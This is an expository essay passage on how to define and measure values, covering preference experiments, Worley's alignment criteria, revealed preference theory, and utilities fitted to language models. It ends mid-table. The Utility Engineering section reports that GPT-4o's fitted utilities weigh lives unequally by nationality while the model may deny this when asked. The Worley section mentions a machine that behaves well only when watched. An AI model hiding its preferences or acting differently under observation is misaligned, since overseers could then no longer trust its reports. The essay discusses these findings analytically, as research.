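Tversky thought that people might ignore small differences in the chance of winning. Suppose Luis chooses the larger prize unless the chances differ by more than 2/24, in which case he chooses the better chance. He then prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *d*, because the chances in each pair are close, but prefers *d* to *a*, because its chance is better by more than 2/24.

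*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested this prediction. He first asked 18 students to choose between neighbouring lotteries and between *a* and *e*. Eight mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbours but the better chance between *a* and *e*, so he invited them back. They chose between each pair of lotteries 20 times over five weekly sessions. Since people don't always make the same choice twice, Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever lottery they chose more than half the time. By this standard, five of the eight had significantly circular preferences.

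In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistics and found that only one student's circle was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then questioned whether choosing one thing over another most of the time shows a preference at all. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest to where she has just taught. Because she teaches in different buildings on different days, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Yet on any given day she ranks the places by distance, so her ranking that day cannot contain a circle.

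They therefore tested a different condition. If a person has some complete and transitive ranking without ties whenever she chooses, though perhaps not always the same one, the probabilities of her choices must satisfy

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

For example, suppose she ranks *x* above *y* 90% of the time and *y* above *z* 90% of the time. She must hold both rankings at once at least 80% of the time, and whenever she does, she also ranks *x* above *z*, so she must choose *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. The professor only just satisfies the condition, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

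Only one of Tversky's eight students violated this condition significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 18 people they had not selected for circular choices. Besides Tversky's lotteries, they used a set with equal average payoffs and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each person made 818 choices, and only one person violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. The test was probably not too lenient, since in simulations it detected about 77% of a wide range of possible violations.

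However, this defence of transitivity limits what we can say about someone's values. The professor has no single ranking of places to meet, and if Rosa's values were like that, we could say how she ranks honesty and kindness only at a particular time. The experiments also could not show whether rankings are complete because, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, the participants had to choose a lottery every time, even if they were indifferent or had no preference.

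Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, objects that the condition can also fail to detect circular preferences. A third of the time, someone might prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Another third of the time, all three preferences might be reversed, and the rest of the time she might rank *x* above *y* above *z*. Her choices would satisfy the condition even though her preferences are circular two thirds of the time.

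Birnbaum's own experiment used lotteries designed to produce circles, taken from Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018). Each lottery has three equally likely prizes. One pays £15, £15 or £3, another always pays £10, and a third pays £27, £5 or £5. The first has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more therefore chooses in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna found that circles could be the most common pattern of choice, but Birnbaum notes that more of them ran in the opposite direction from the one this rule predicts.

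Birnbaum's 22 participants faced each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. He assumed that people who changed their answer within a session had made a mistake, and used these changes to estimate the error rate. For example, someone who makes a mistake 10% of the time should give two different answers in 18% of sessions. After he allowed for mistakes, seven of the 22 showed significant signs of circular preferences at least some of the time, and 14 seemed to have changed their preferences during the study.

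Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to test whether circular choices reflect circular preferences or mistakes. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and slowly when they are nearly indifferent and so more likely to make a mistake. If the circles came from mistakes, they should usually include a slow choice. But 54% of the circles in one earlier experiment, and 90% in another, contained only choices that were fast by that person's own standard. Typically, someone accepted several small reductions in the prize for slightly better chances of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much bigger prize.

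Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that their full method, which does not rely on this rough division into fast and slow choices, settles the debate. People may choose quickly because they are following a crude rule, such as taking the better chance whenever the difference looks large. Someone who reliably follows such a rule still chooses in a circle, so this would show at most that the choices express a rule and not a preference.

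Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, one of which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used. They found strong support for models that violate Regenwetter's condition in 27 of 116 people, although the original researchers had screened out another 26. Most of the 27 probably weighed the difference in chance against the difference in prize instead of ignoring small differences, as Luis did.

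So a minority of people seem to have circular preferences some of the time, at least about unfamiliar lotteries with small prizes. These experiments are weaker evidence about how people rank values they have lived with for years, such as honesty and kindness.

### How psychologists rank values

Psychologists have usually asked people directly how important their values are. Rokeach's task has two lists of 18 values. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes one list as preferred end states, such as freedom, and the other as preferred ways of behaving, such as being honest. Participants rank the values on each list from 1 to 18 by importance as guiding principles in their lives.

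The ranking task produces an order without ties, gaps or circles, even if the participant's values contain them. If honesty and politeness matter equally to Rosa, she still has to rank one above the other. She also never has to compare freedom with honesty, which are in different lists, so the task produces two separate rankings. To test whether her values have this order, a psychologist would have to ask her about each list's 153 pairs one at a time, and let her answer "equal" or "I can't say".

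Schwartz includes relative importance in his definition of values. He says that people order their values by importance, and that the relative importance of the values at stake guides what they do. In his best-known questionnaire, participants rate each value on a numerical scale, so two values can tie, but every pair can be compared and the ranking cannot be cyclic. Schwartz also arranges values in a circle by compatibility, which does not imply a cyclic ranking. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, are compatible, while distant ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

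Schwartz's definition supports the view that a person's values must be ranked relative to one another. But a ranking of general values does not determine how people rank particular acts. Rosa may put honesty above kindness and still praise a friend's bad haircut, because the lie is small and the truth would hurt. To predict this, we would need to know how much is at stake for each value and how much more she cares about honesty than kindness, which is a cardinal question.

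Oyserman adds that values tend to affect behaviour only when something brings them to mind, and that what a value means to a person depends on the context. So the order in which Rosa ranks her values at a desk may not be the order she follows in front of her friend.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can fail to be equally good even if neither is better than the other. Her small-improvement argument is about goodness, but a version of it applies to people's preferences. Suppose Rosa is choosing between becoming a nurse and becoming a music teacher.

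1. She does not prefer either job to the other.
2. She prefers nursing with slightly higher pay to nursing with the original pay.
3. She does not prefer nursing with slightly higher pay to teaching.
4. If nursing with the original pay tied with teaching, then by transitivity and step 2 she would prefer the better-paid nursing job to teaching.
5. So the original jobs do not tie.

Chang calls such options "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. One could instead say that Rosa's ranking has a gap. Either way, her ranking is incomplete, since neither job ranks at least as high as the other.

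Birnbaum mentions a similar example in which someone chooses a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. He always chooses Rome plus a dollar over Rome, but still chooses Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time. If he were indifferent between the cities, the extra dollar should make him choose Rome every time.

A defender of complete rankings can reply that the traveller is never indifferent. On some days he greatly prefers Rome and on others Paris, so a dollar makes no difference to his choice. Similarly, Rosa may waver between preferring nursing and preferring teaching. This reply uses the same idea as the example of the professor, and it is probably right about some hard choices. But it seems less plausible for people who spend weeks on a decision without feeling drawn to one side even briefly.

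One might also reply that Rosa prefers one of the jobs without knowing which. The same claim about goodness is easier to believe, since one job could be better for reasons nobody has discovered. But a preference that affected neither Rosa's feelings nor her choices, even when she had all the facts, would hardly be a preference. A more promising reply, from the philosopher John Broome, is that in such cases it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If Rosa's preferences are vague in this way, steps 1 and 3 are not definitely true.

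A definition of held values does not have to settle the dispute. If Rosa ranks nursing above working in a bank, nursing has a place in her ordering even if nothing determines how it compares with teaching.

### Comparing the rankings of two agents

Worley wanted to use rankings to say when a machine shares a person's values. Simply comparing their utilities would not work, because a 3 on Rosa's scale need not mean the same as a 3 on the machine's. Worley compared the order of their preferences instead. If *h*(*x*) is Rosa's utility for *x* and *a*(*x*) is the machine's, Worley's Statement 1 counts the machine as aligned with Rosa over a set of options if, for all *x* and *y* in the set,

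*h*(*x*) ≤ *h*(*y*) implies *a*(*x*) ≤ *a*(*y*).

Worley wanted the machine to share all of Rosa's preferences and never hold the opposite of one. Where she had no preference, the machine could prefer either option. Suppose Rosa likes tea and coffee equally, prefers both to cocoa, and might be served by any of four machines.

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Meets Statement 1 | Keeps her strict preferences |
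|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Copying machine | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Tie-breaking machine | 3 | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Contrary machine | 1 | 1 | 2 | No | No |

The indifferent machine meets Statement 1 because all its numbers are equal, so *a*(*x*) ≤ *a*(*y*) is always true. If it were also indifferent about everything else, it would count as aligned with Rosa, Marco and the neighbours Marco is feuding with, even though it would have no preference between making tea and flooding the kitchen.

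Statement 1 also removes the freedom Worley wanted to allow. Rosa's utilities for tea and coffee are equal, so each is less than or equal to the other. The same must then be true of the machine's utilities, so they must be equal too. A machine that preferred to serve tea because it was cheaper would therefore count as misaligned.

The obvious correction is to preserve only strict preferences, so that *h*(*x*) < *h*(*y*) implies *a*(*x*) < *a*(*y*). This excludes the indifferent machine and allows the tie-breaking one, as Worley intended, but it works less well when the options include risks. If Rosa and the tie-breaking machine both judge a gamble by its average utility, they can disagree about whether to take coffee for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of tea and a 10% chance of cocoa. Rosa values coffee at 2 and the gamble at 1.9, so she prefers coffee. The machine also values coffee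 at 2, but because it breaks the tie in favour of tea, it values the gamble at 2.8 and would risk giving her cocoa.

A machine with a weaker preference for tea would still make this mistake if the risk of cocoa were small enough. To avoid it, the machine would have to follow Rosa's preferences first and consult its own only when she was indifferent between the options. As in the example of honesty and kindness, it may be impossible to represent such a ranking by giving each option a single number.

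Statement 2 replaces utilities with rankings. If Rosa ranks *y* at least as high as *x*, the machine must do so too. This allows for people whose rankings have gaps or run in circles, and who therefore have no utility function. Statement 2 has the same faults as Statement 1, and requiring the machine to preserve only strict preferences again fixes them for a simple list of drinks. But if Rosa's strict preferences run in a circle, a machine that has a utility function cannot share them all.

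In Statement 3, Rosa and the machine now rank thoughts, or axias, instead of options such as drinks. Worley notices that they cannot rank the same thoughts, because each agent's thoughts are its own. If the statement applied only to thoughts they shared, it would apply to none, and every machine would count as aligned. Worley solves this by saying that the machine has thoughts about Rosa's thoughts, of the form {machine, experience, {Rosa, experience, *x*}}. Together these make up its model of her.

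In Statement 4, the machine is aligned if it ranks *y* at least as high as *x* whenever Rosa does *in its model of her*. Worley recognizes that a very crude model would make this trivial. A machine that thought Rosa cared only about the temperature of her drinks could satisfy Statement 4 by wanting to serve them all hot. Rosa also couldn't check, because she has no access to the machine's thoughts.

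Statement 5 therefore adds a requirement about Rosa's model of the machine. Whenever the machine ranks *y* at least as high as *x* in her model of it, she must also rank *y* at least as high as *x*. Worley keeps the requirement from Statement 4 because otherwise a machine could qualify by behaving well only when Rosa was watching. In Worley's informal summary, the machine must learn her values, and she must know enough about it to believe that it shares them.

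If both models are accurate, Statement 5 is too strict because it requires the machine's ranking to be identical to Rosa's. Worley rejected a similar requirement at the outset, since a machine will have preferences about things that don't matter to people, such as details of its own program.

Statement 5 is too lenient if the models are inaccurate. Suppose a machine is indifferent to everything and wrongly thinks that Rosa is too, while she wrongly thinks that it shares all her preferences. Each agent's ranking fits its model of the other, so the machine counts as aligned. Statement 5 should also require the models to be accurate, at least about the things that matter to Rosa.

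The privacy of thoughts may be less of an obstacle than Worley supposes. Only Rosa has her thought of rain, but the machine can think about the same rain. If agents rank the things they think about rather than the thoughts themselves, Rosa and the machine can rank the same things, and corrected versions of Statements 1 and 2 can compare their rankings. The machine would still have to learn Rosa's ranking, probably mostly from what she says and does.

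## Defining values by behaviour

Rosa's friends are sure that she values honesty because they have seen her hand back extra change and admit her mistakes. People who connect values with behaviour in this way may be making any of three claims.

1. Values are patterns of choice. Rosa values honesty because she regularly chooses honest acts over dishonest ones.
2. Values are dispositions to choose. Rosa values honesty because she would choose honest acts, whether or not the occasion ever arises.
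3. Choices are evidence of values. Rosa's honest acts are a sign that she values honesty, but valuing it is something else.

The candidate definition requires a mental state, so it fits the third claim, and it fits the second if a disposition can be a mental state. It conflicts with the first, but the first has an obvious weakness. Rosa has never had to choose between her savings and Marco's life, so no pattern in her past choices shows that she values his life more, though she surely does.

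### Revealed preference

Economists have the most developed theory of this kind. Starting in 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices instead of their feelings. Someone who takes tea when she could have had coffee reveals a preference for tea over coffee. An economist can collect many such choices and check whether they are consistent with each other.

One test is contraction consistency. If someone picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and cocoa, she should still pick tea if the café runs out of cocoa. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that if a person's choices pass all the standard tests of this sort, exactly one weak order accounts for them. In that ideal case, the order contains no information that her choices lack, so it hardly matters whether it describes her mind or only her choices.

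Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest shows a problem with defining values by behaviour. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. The first choice implies he prefers medium to small and the second implies the opposite, so no ranking of the apples fits both. His choices still make sense, because they reflect both his appetite and his manners. He would take the largest apple at home, but he thinks it rude to do so at dinner.

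An economist can repair the ranking by describing the options more fully, so that "a medium apple when there is a larger one" differs from "the largest apple on the plate". But, as with Armstrong's similar proposal, a sufficiently detailed description can make any choices consistent. It also doesn't show why the guest chose as he did. He may care about being considerate, want his hostess to think well of him, or follow the rule out of habit. Only the first explanation makes consideration for others one of his held values. Dietrich and List argue that we can't tell from these choices which explanation is right, but that his own account or his conduct elsewhere might show us.

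*Private and Public Preferences*, a 1990 article on the same theory, describes a person who joins a riot against the government. He evidently would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may just think it is more dangerous to stay on the sidelines. A choice therefore trivially reveals a preference for the chosen act, but often does not reveal the aim behind it. When Ana tells a customer the truth because he is an antiques expert, her choice shows only that she prefers to tell the truth to this customer.

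### Mentalists and behaviourists

A further difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose that at a party Rosa picks up a glass of gin, thinking it is water, and leaves the lemonade. She has chosen gin over lemonade, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that she prefers gin. To avoid that mistake, an economist must take account of what she believed. Critics say that revealed preference theory then depends on the mental states it was meant to avoid.

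Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this criticism. In her view, revealed preference theorists need a "limited mentalism" about the options, which they should describe with the agent's beliefs in mind, but preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. On this description, Rosa chose what she took to be water, which deals well with the gin case. A similar description would make the dinner guest's choices consistent. But economists can use "preference" in Thoma's sense without supposing that it means the same as valuing. A man who takes the smaller apple purely to impress his hostess and one who does so out of consideration may have the same preferences at her table but different values.

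Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, on which preferences and beliefs are real states that help to produce behaviour. Behaviourists treat them as only ways of redescribing behaviour. Dietrich and List mainly criticise Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who called for a "mindless economics" that uses only choices as evidence and makes claims only about choices. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about something other than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up broken pots to develop theories about the people who used them.

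Their main argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decisions contain something that plays the role of preference, by motivating the agent's actions.
2. In a normal science, people should provisionally accept that whatever the best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally accept that preferences are real, just as physicists accept that electrons are real despite detecting only their traces. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Daniel Hausman also thinks preferences are real, but he considers them part of the everyday world, like tables and chairs, and in need of no such defence. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes mentalism as the majority view among philosophers who study decisions.

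The argument is persuasive about Rosa, but it may apply too widely. Economists also attribute preferences to firms, and their theories of firms may be just as good. A bakery that always picks the cheapest flour would then have a real preference for cheap flour, in addition to the preferences of its owners and staff. Some mentalists welcome this result, but the others must explain what a preference needs besides its role in producing choices.

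A functionalist, who defines a mental state by the role it plays, faces a related problem. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist claims about the mind reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, a functionalist who says that Rosa values honesty is describing her dispositions, and the second and third claims about behaviour are much closer than they look. But what these dispositions cover depends on what counts as an output. If outputs include feeling guilty after a lie and admiring honesty in others, Rosa's disposition covers far more than her choices, and is close to the cluster of choices, feelings and statements that seemed the best answer to people who deny that values exist.

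Behaviourists also need to show how preferences can explain anything. If Rosa's preference for tea is just a pattern in her choices, then "she chose tea because she prefers it" seems to mean only that she chose tea because she chooses tea. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers that an explanation need not give a cause. On a unificationist view, a theory explains facts by bringing many of them under a few patterns. One ranking might cover everything Rosa orders in a year, and it would be more informative than a list of her orders. This is a good defence of the economist's practice, but it is less help with Luis, who wants to know what makes him smoke and whether he could change it.

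### Worley's inputs and regularities

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley distinguishes values from preferences by their causal relation to decisions. Worley proposes that some process in a person generates decisions, which lead to actions. Values are the inputs that determine what the process decides. Preferences are statistical regularities in the resulting actions, so they come causally after decisions, whereas most theories place them before. Luis's preference for a cigarette after dinner, for example, would be a regularity in what he does. It would summarise his smoking without causing it, just as the fact that a river floods in spring summarises floods caused by melting snow.

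Worley admits that this is not completely true of people who notice their own regularities. Luis may realise that he always buys cigarettes on the way home on Fridays and start taking another street. His preference, or at least his knowledge of it, is then an input to a decision.

The commenter who regards preferences as higher-level patterns in what people do objected that preferences come neither before nor after decisions. Worley replied that this was probably correct and that the original claim may have gone too far. This seems right, because if a preference is a pattern in a whole series of decisions, it has no place in the causal chain that leads to any one of them. A standing disposition, by contrast, exists before the decision and can help explain it.

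The commenter also doubted that the inputs should be called "values", and asked whether the name applied to all of them. Luis's decision to smoke depends on his craving, but also on his belief that there is a cigarette in his pocket and the smell from the next table. A definition of values has to specify which inputs count. Worley's best guess is valence, which brings back the problem of separating Rosa's attachment to honesty from her craving for crisps.

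### A theorem about behaviour and values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that evidence from a person's choices would not settle what they value, even if an observer knew everything they would ever do.

Their model has three parts. A policy, π, lists what the person does in every possible situation. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much the person wants it. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy, and so contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy when *p*(*R*) = π.

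The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Observers can therefore attribute any values to a person if they can assume anything about how the person reasons.

Suppose that Marco has had three chances to be kind to his neighbours. He kept a parcel of theirs that came to his house, left their fence lying after it blew down, and refused when they asked for his ladder. At least three agents would have done the same.

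| Agent | Reward for the unkind act | Reward for the kind act | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational enemy | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the higher reward |
| A friend who does the opposite of what he values | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lower reward |
| An agent with no values | 0 | 0 | Keep the parcel, leave the fence, refuse the ladder |

Watching Marco for longer would not help. If he lends the ladder next week, each description needs one more entry, and all three will fit again. Defining values by dispositions to choose instead of patterns of choice doesn't remove the problem either, because the theorem is about complete policies, which cover everything Marco is disposed to do.

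The natural response is that the second and third agents are contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

1. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
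2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of program are enough to produce any of the three agents in the table.
3. These agents are therefore among the simplest that fit.

A realistic description of Marco would probably be longer, because it has to specify his mistakes. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to account for the size of such effects, and for why this one seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex, since they have no exact definition of "realistic".

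Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any realistic pair and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, the new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. So we cannot use simplicity to determine whether Marco wants to hurt his neighbours or wants to be kind to them and systematically gets it wrong.

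These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the realistic description was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measuring the time a program takes to run, and spreading the complexity evenly between planner and reward function, but neither seems to solve the problem.

A strict behaviourist can accept all this, because if Marco's values are nothing more than his policy, the three descriptions do not conflict. But then no one can fail to act on their values. If Luis misreads a number and takes the wrong bus, the behaviourist has to say that he valued taking that bus. A definition of held values must apply to people who reason badly, so it must distinguish what someone wants from how well they pursue it, and behaviour alone does not supply that distinction.

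### Are the missing assumptions normative?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They compare their result to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". If they are right, a non-normative account of values has a problem, because nobody could apply it without a norm.

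The comparison with the is-ought gap is misleading in one respect, because whether Marco wants to hurt his neighbours is a question about what is the case, not what ought to be. The theorem shows that facts about behaviour don't determine facts about wants. Physicists face the same kind of gap when they infer a particle from the trail of droplets it left, and they don't need a moral theory to make that inference.

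Some of the assumptions look like ordinary psychology. Probably few people systematically do the opposite of what they want. A commenter on Worley's agenda said that he judges his friends by much more than their behaviour, including evolutionary psychology and what he would do in their place. Worley took this as confirmation that observers need normative assumptions, but evidence can support or refute a belief about how human minds usually work.

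Still, this evidence is hard to collect, because to find out how often people do what they want, a psychologist must already know what some of them want. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds an excellent hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob is betting as if he has them. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the tens. Her call alone doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose.

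If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a human brain has no labels. If Alice were human, her feelings and sincere reports would help, but we interpret those using assumptions too.

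Armstrong and Mindermann's word "normative" fits better when an assumption depends on the observer's own standard of good reasoning. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Two observers with different standards might attribute different values to Alice from the same evidence. The theorem does not settle the general question of whether any interpreter can avoid such standards.

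The theorem also allows researchers to infer values from behaviour if they first make an assumption about how people choose. If people always chose the best means to their ends, researchers who watched them in enough different environments could work out their reward functions, apart from harmless uncertainties such as the zero point and unit of the scale. A weaker assumption is that people are "noisily rational", choosing better options more often but making random mistakes. This explains some data better, but it fails for Luis, whose lapses are frequent and all in one direction, so an observer would conclude that he wants to smoke. Other researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a method that starts from noisy rationality and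 adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors. How reliably any of these methods recovers values depends on how accurately its starting assumptions describe people.

### Criteria used in choosing

Another approach also ties values to choice, but looks at the considerations behind a person's choices. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Taylor thought of values as a kind of language for comparing options, in which one action may look noble and another mundane.

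Suppose Rosa wants to catch up with an old friend at a restaurant that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Both criteria affect her choice, but only the second is a value on this definition. The first matters only because she can't eat at a closed restaurant, whereas the second reflects the closeness she cares about in friendship.

The definition deals well with several hard cases. Ana believes that honesty is good but never uses it to choose between options, so honesty isn't one of her values. The dinner guest's two motives are two criteria, and we can ask whether he cares about each for its own sake. The definition also treats preferences as products of values. Klingefjord and colleagues cite theorists who have worked out mathematically how a set of criteria can generate preferences between options.

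Rosa chooses crisps by how salty they are, and she wants the salt for its own sake, so saltiness seems to be a non-instrumental criterion. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude such cases by explaining that a value involves something greater that the chooser wants to uphold, honour or cherish, and finds intrinsically beautiful, good or true. Their definition depends mostly on this explanation. Like Watson's and Scheffler's accounts, it needs no moral facts but may leave out small children.

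Finding out which criteria people use is also difficult. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an AI system should consider when it answers difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The interview might record whether the answer encourages the person to make her own choice, rather than just "freedom". Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. That suggests that they recognised the criteria as theirs, but not that they use them, because someone may sincerely endorse one criterion in an interview and choose by a less flattering one in daily life.

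### Rankings fitted to language models

Language models are a useful test of behavioural definitions because their answers can form an orderly ranking even though nobody has established that they experience anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 models using 500 outcomes described in short sentences, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

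The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested only the most informative ones. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and looked for the values that best fitted the formula

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

Here Φ converts the scaled difference between two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

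The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random strict preferences would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from activity inside the models, more accurately in larger ones. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

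The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny this preference if asked directly. As with Luis, the choices and the statements disagree, so a definition of values has to say which of them counts.

One weakness is that the questions left no way to decline. When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. If it answers A ten times in each order, each outcome is chosen ten times out of twenty, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They point out that averaging the two orders makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would remove a habit of answering A whether or not it expressed indifference, so the better fit is only weak evidence for their interpretation. Averaging also can't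 distinguish a model that ranks two outcomes equally from one that has no ranking between them.

A second difficulty is that the method may measure the ranking of a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as different politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. So one model can produce very different rankings depending on whom it is told to imitate. The ranking it gives without such an instruction may belong to another character, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. If so, we can't infer the model's own values from its consistent answers, just as we can't infer how an actor spends his own money from his consistent choices when playing a miser.

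Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on the wording of their questions. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options. They also changed little when the questions came after long passages of unrelated software text. The utilities are therefore unlikely to be an accident of wording, but a well-trained imitation of values could be equally stable. The choices were also hypothetical, so the models lost nothing by answering as they did.

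The first and second behavioural claims seem to imply that these models have values, at least if answering A or B counts as choosing. Under Dietrich and List's mentalism, that is a reasonable hypothesis if something inside the models plays the role of preference, and there is some internal evidence that something does. An account based on caring would require more evidence, because nothing in the experiment shows that a model fears, enjoys or regrets anything. The candidate definition does not exclude the models just because they lack an experience such as owning a parrot, since it allows objects that an agent can imagine without experiencing them.

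However, an orderly ranking can't be enough. A spreadsheet that gave each of the 500 outcomes a random number and always returned the larger would rank them without any circles, but it would value nothing. The language models' rankings, unlike the spreadsheet's, also predict their answers to other kinds of questions. A ranking would be better evidence of valuing if it stayed the same when the model's role changed, and if the model acted on it even when a task gave it a reason not to. Rosa's friends similarly trust her honesty mainly because she has told the truth when a lie would have been easier.

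## How descriptive values differ from rational preferences

When researchers fit utilities to a language model's answers, the utilities describe the model's choices without implying that it should have made them. But many decision theorists use the same kind of function to describe how a rational person's preferences should fit together, so it is easy to mistake any theory of preferences for a theory of rationality.

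### The axioms of expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, require a person's ranking of lotteries to be a weak order, with no gaps or circles. The other two concern risk:

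- *Continuity.* If she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she ranks level with B.
- *Independence.* If she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does so when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

Someone violates continuity if she would not accept even the tiniest chance of death to gain ten dollars. Many people think they would refuse any such chance, but they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though a car might hit them.

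Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome *o* a utility *u*(*o*) such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(lottery) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *o*₁, and so on. Suppose Rosa prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. Her attitude to risk thus provides cardinal information that a ranking of the three cities lacks.

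### Two ways to read the axioms

The axioms of expected utility theory can be read as a description of people's preferences, which experiments can refute, or as requirements of reason, in which case someone who violates them is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that economists may also use expected utility just to predict choices, without claiming to describe how people make them. These predictions often fail, but that does not settle how people should choose.

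The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous failure. In this version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

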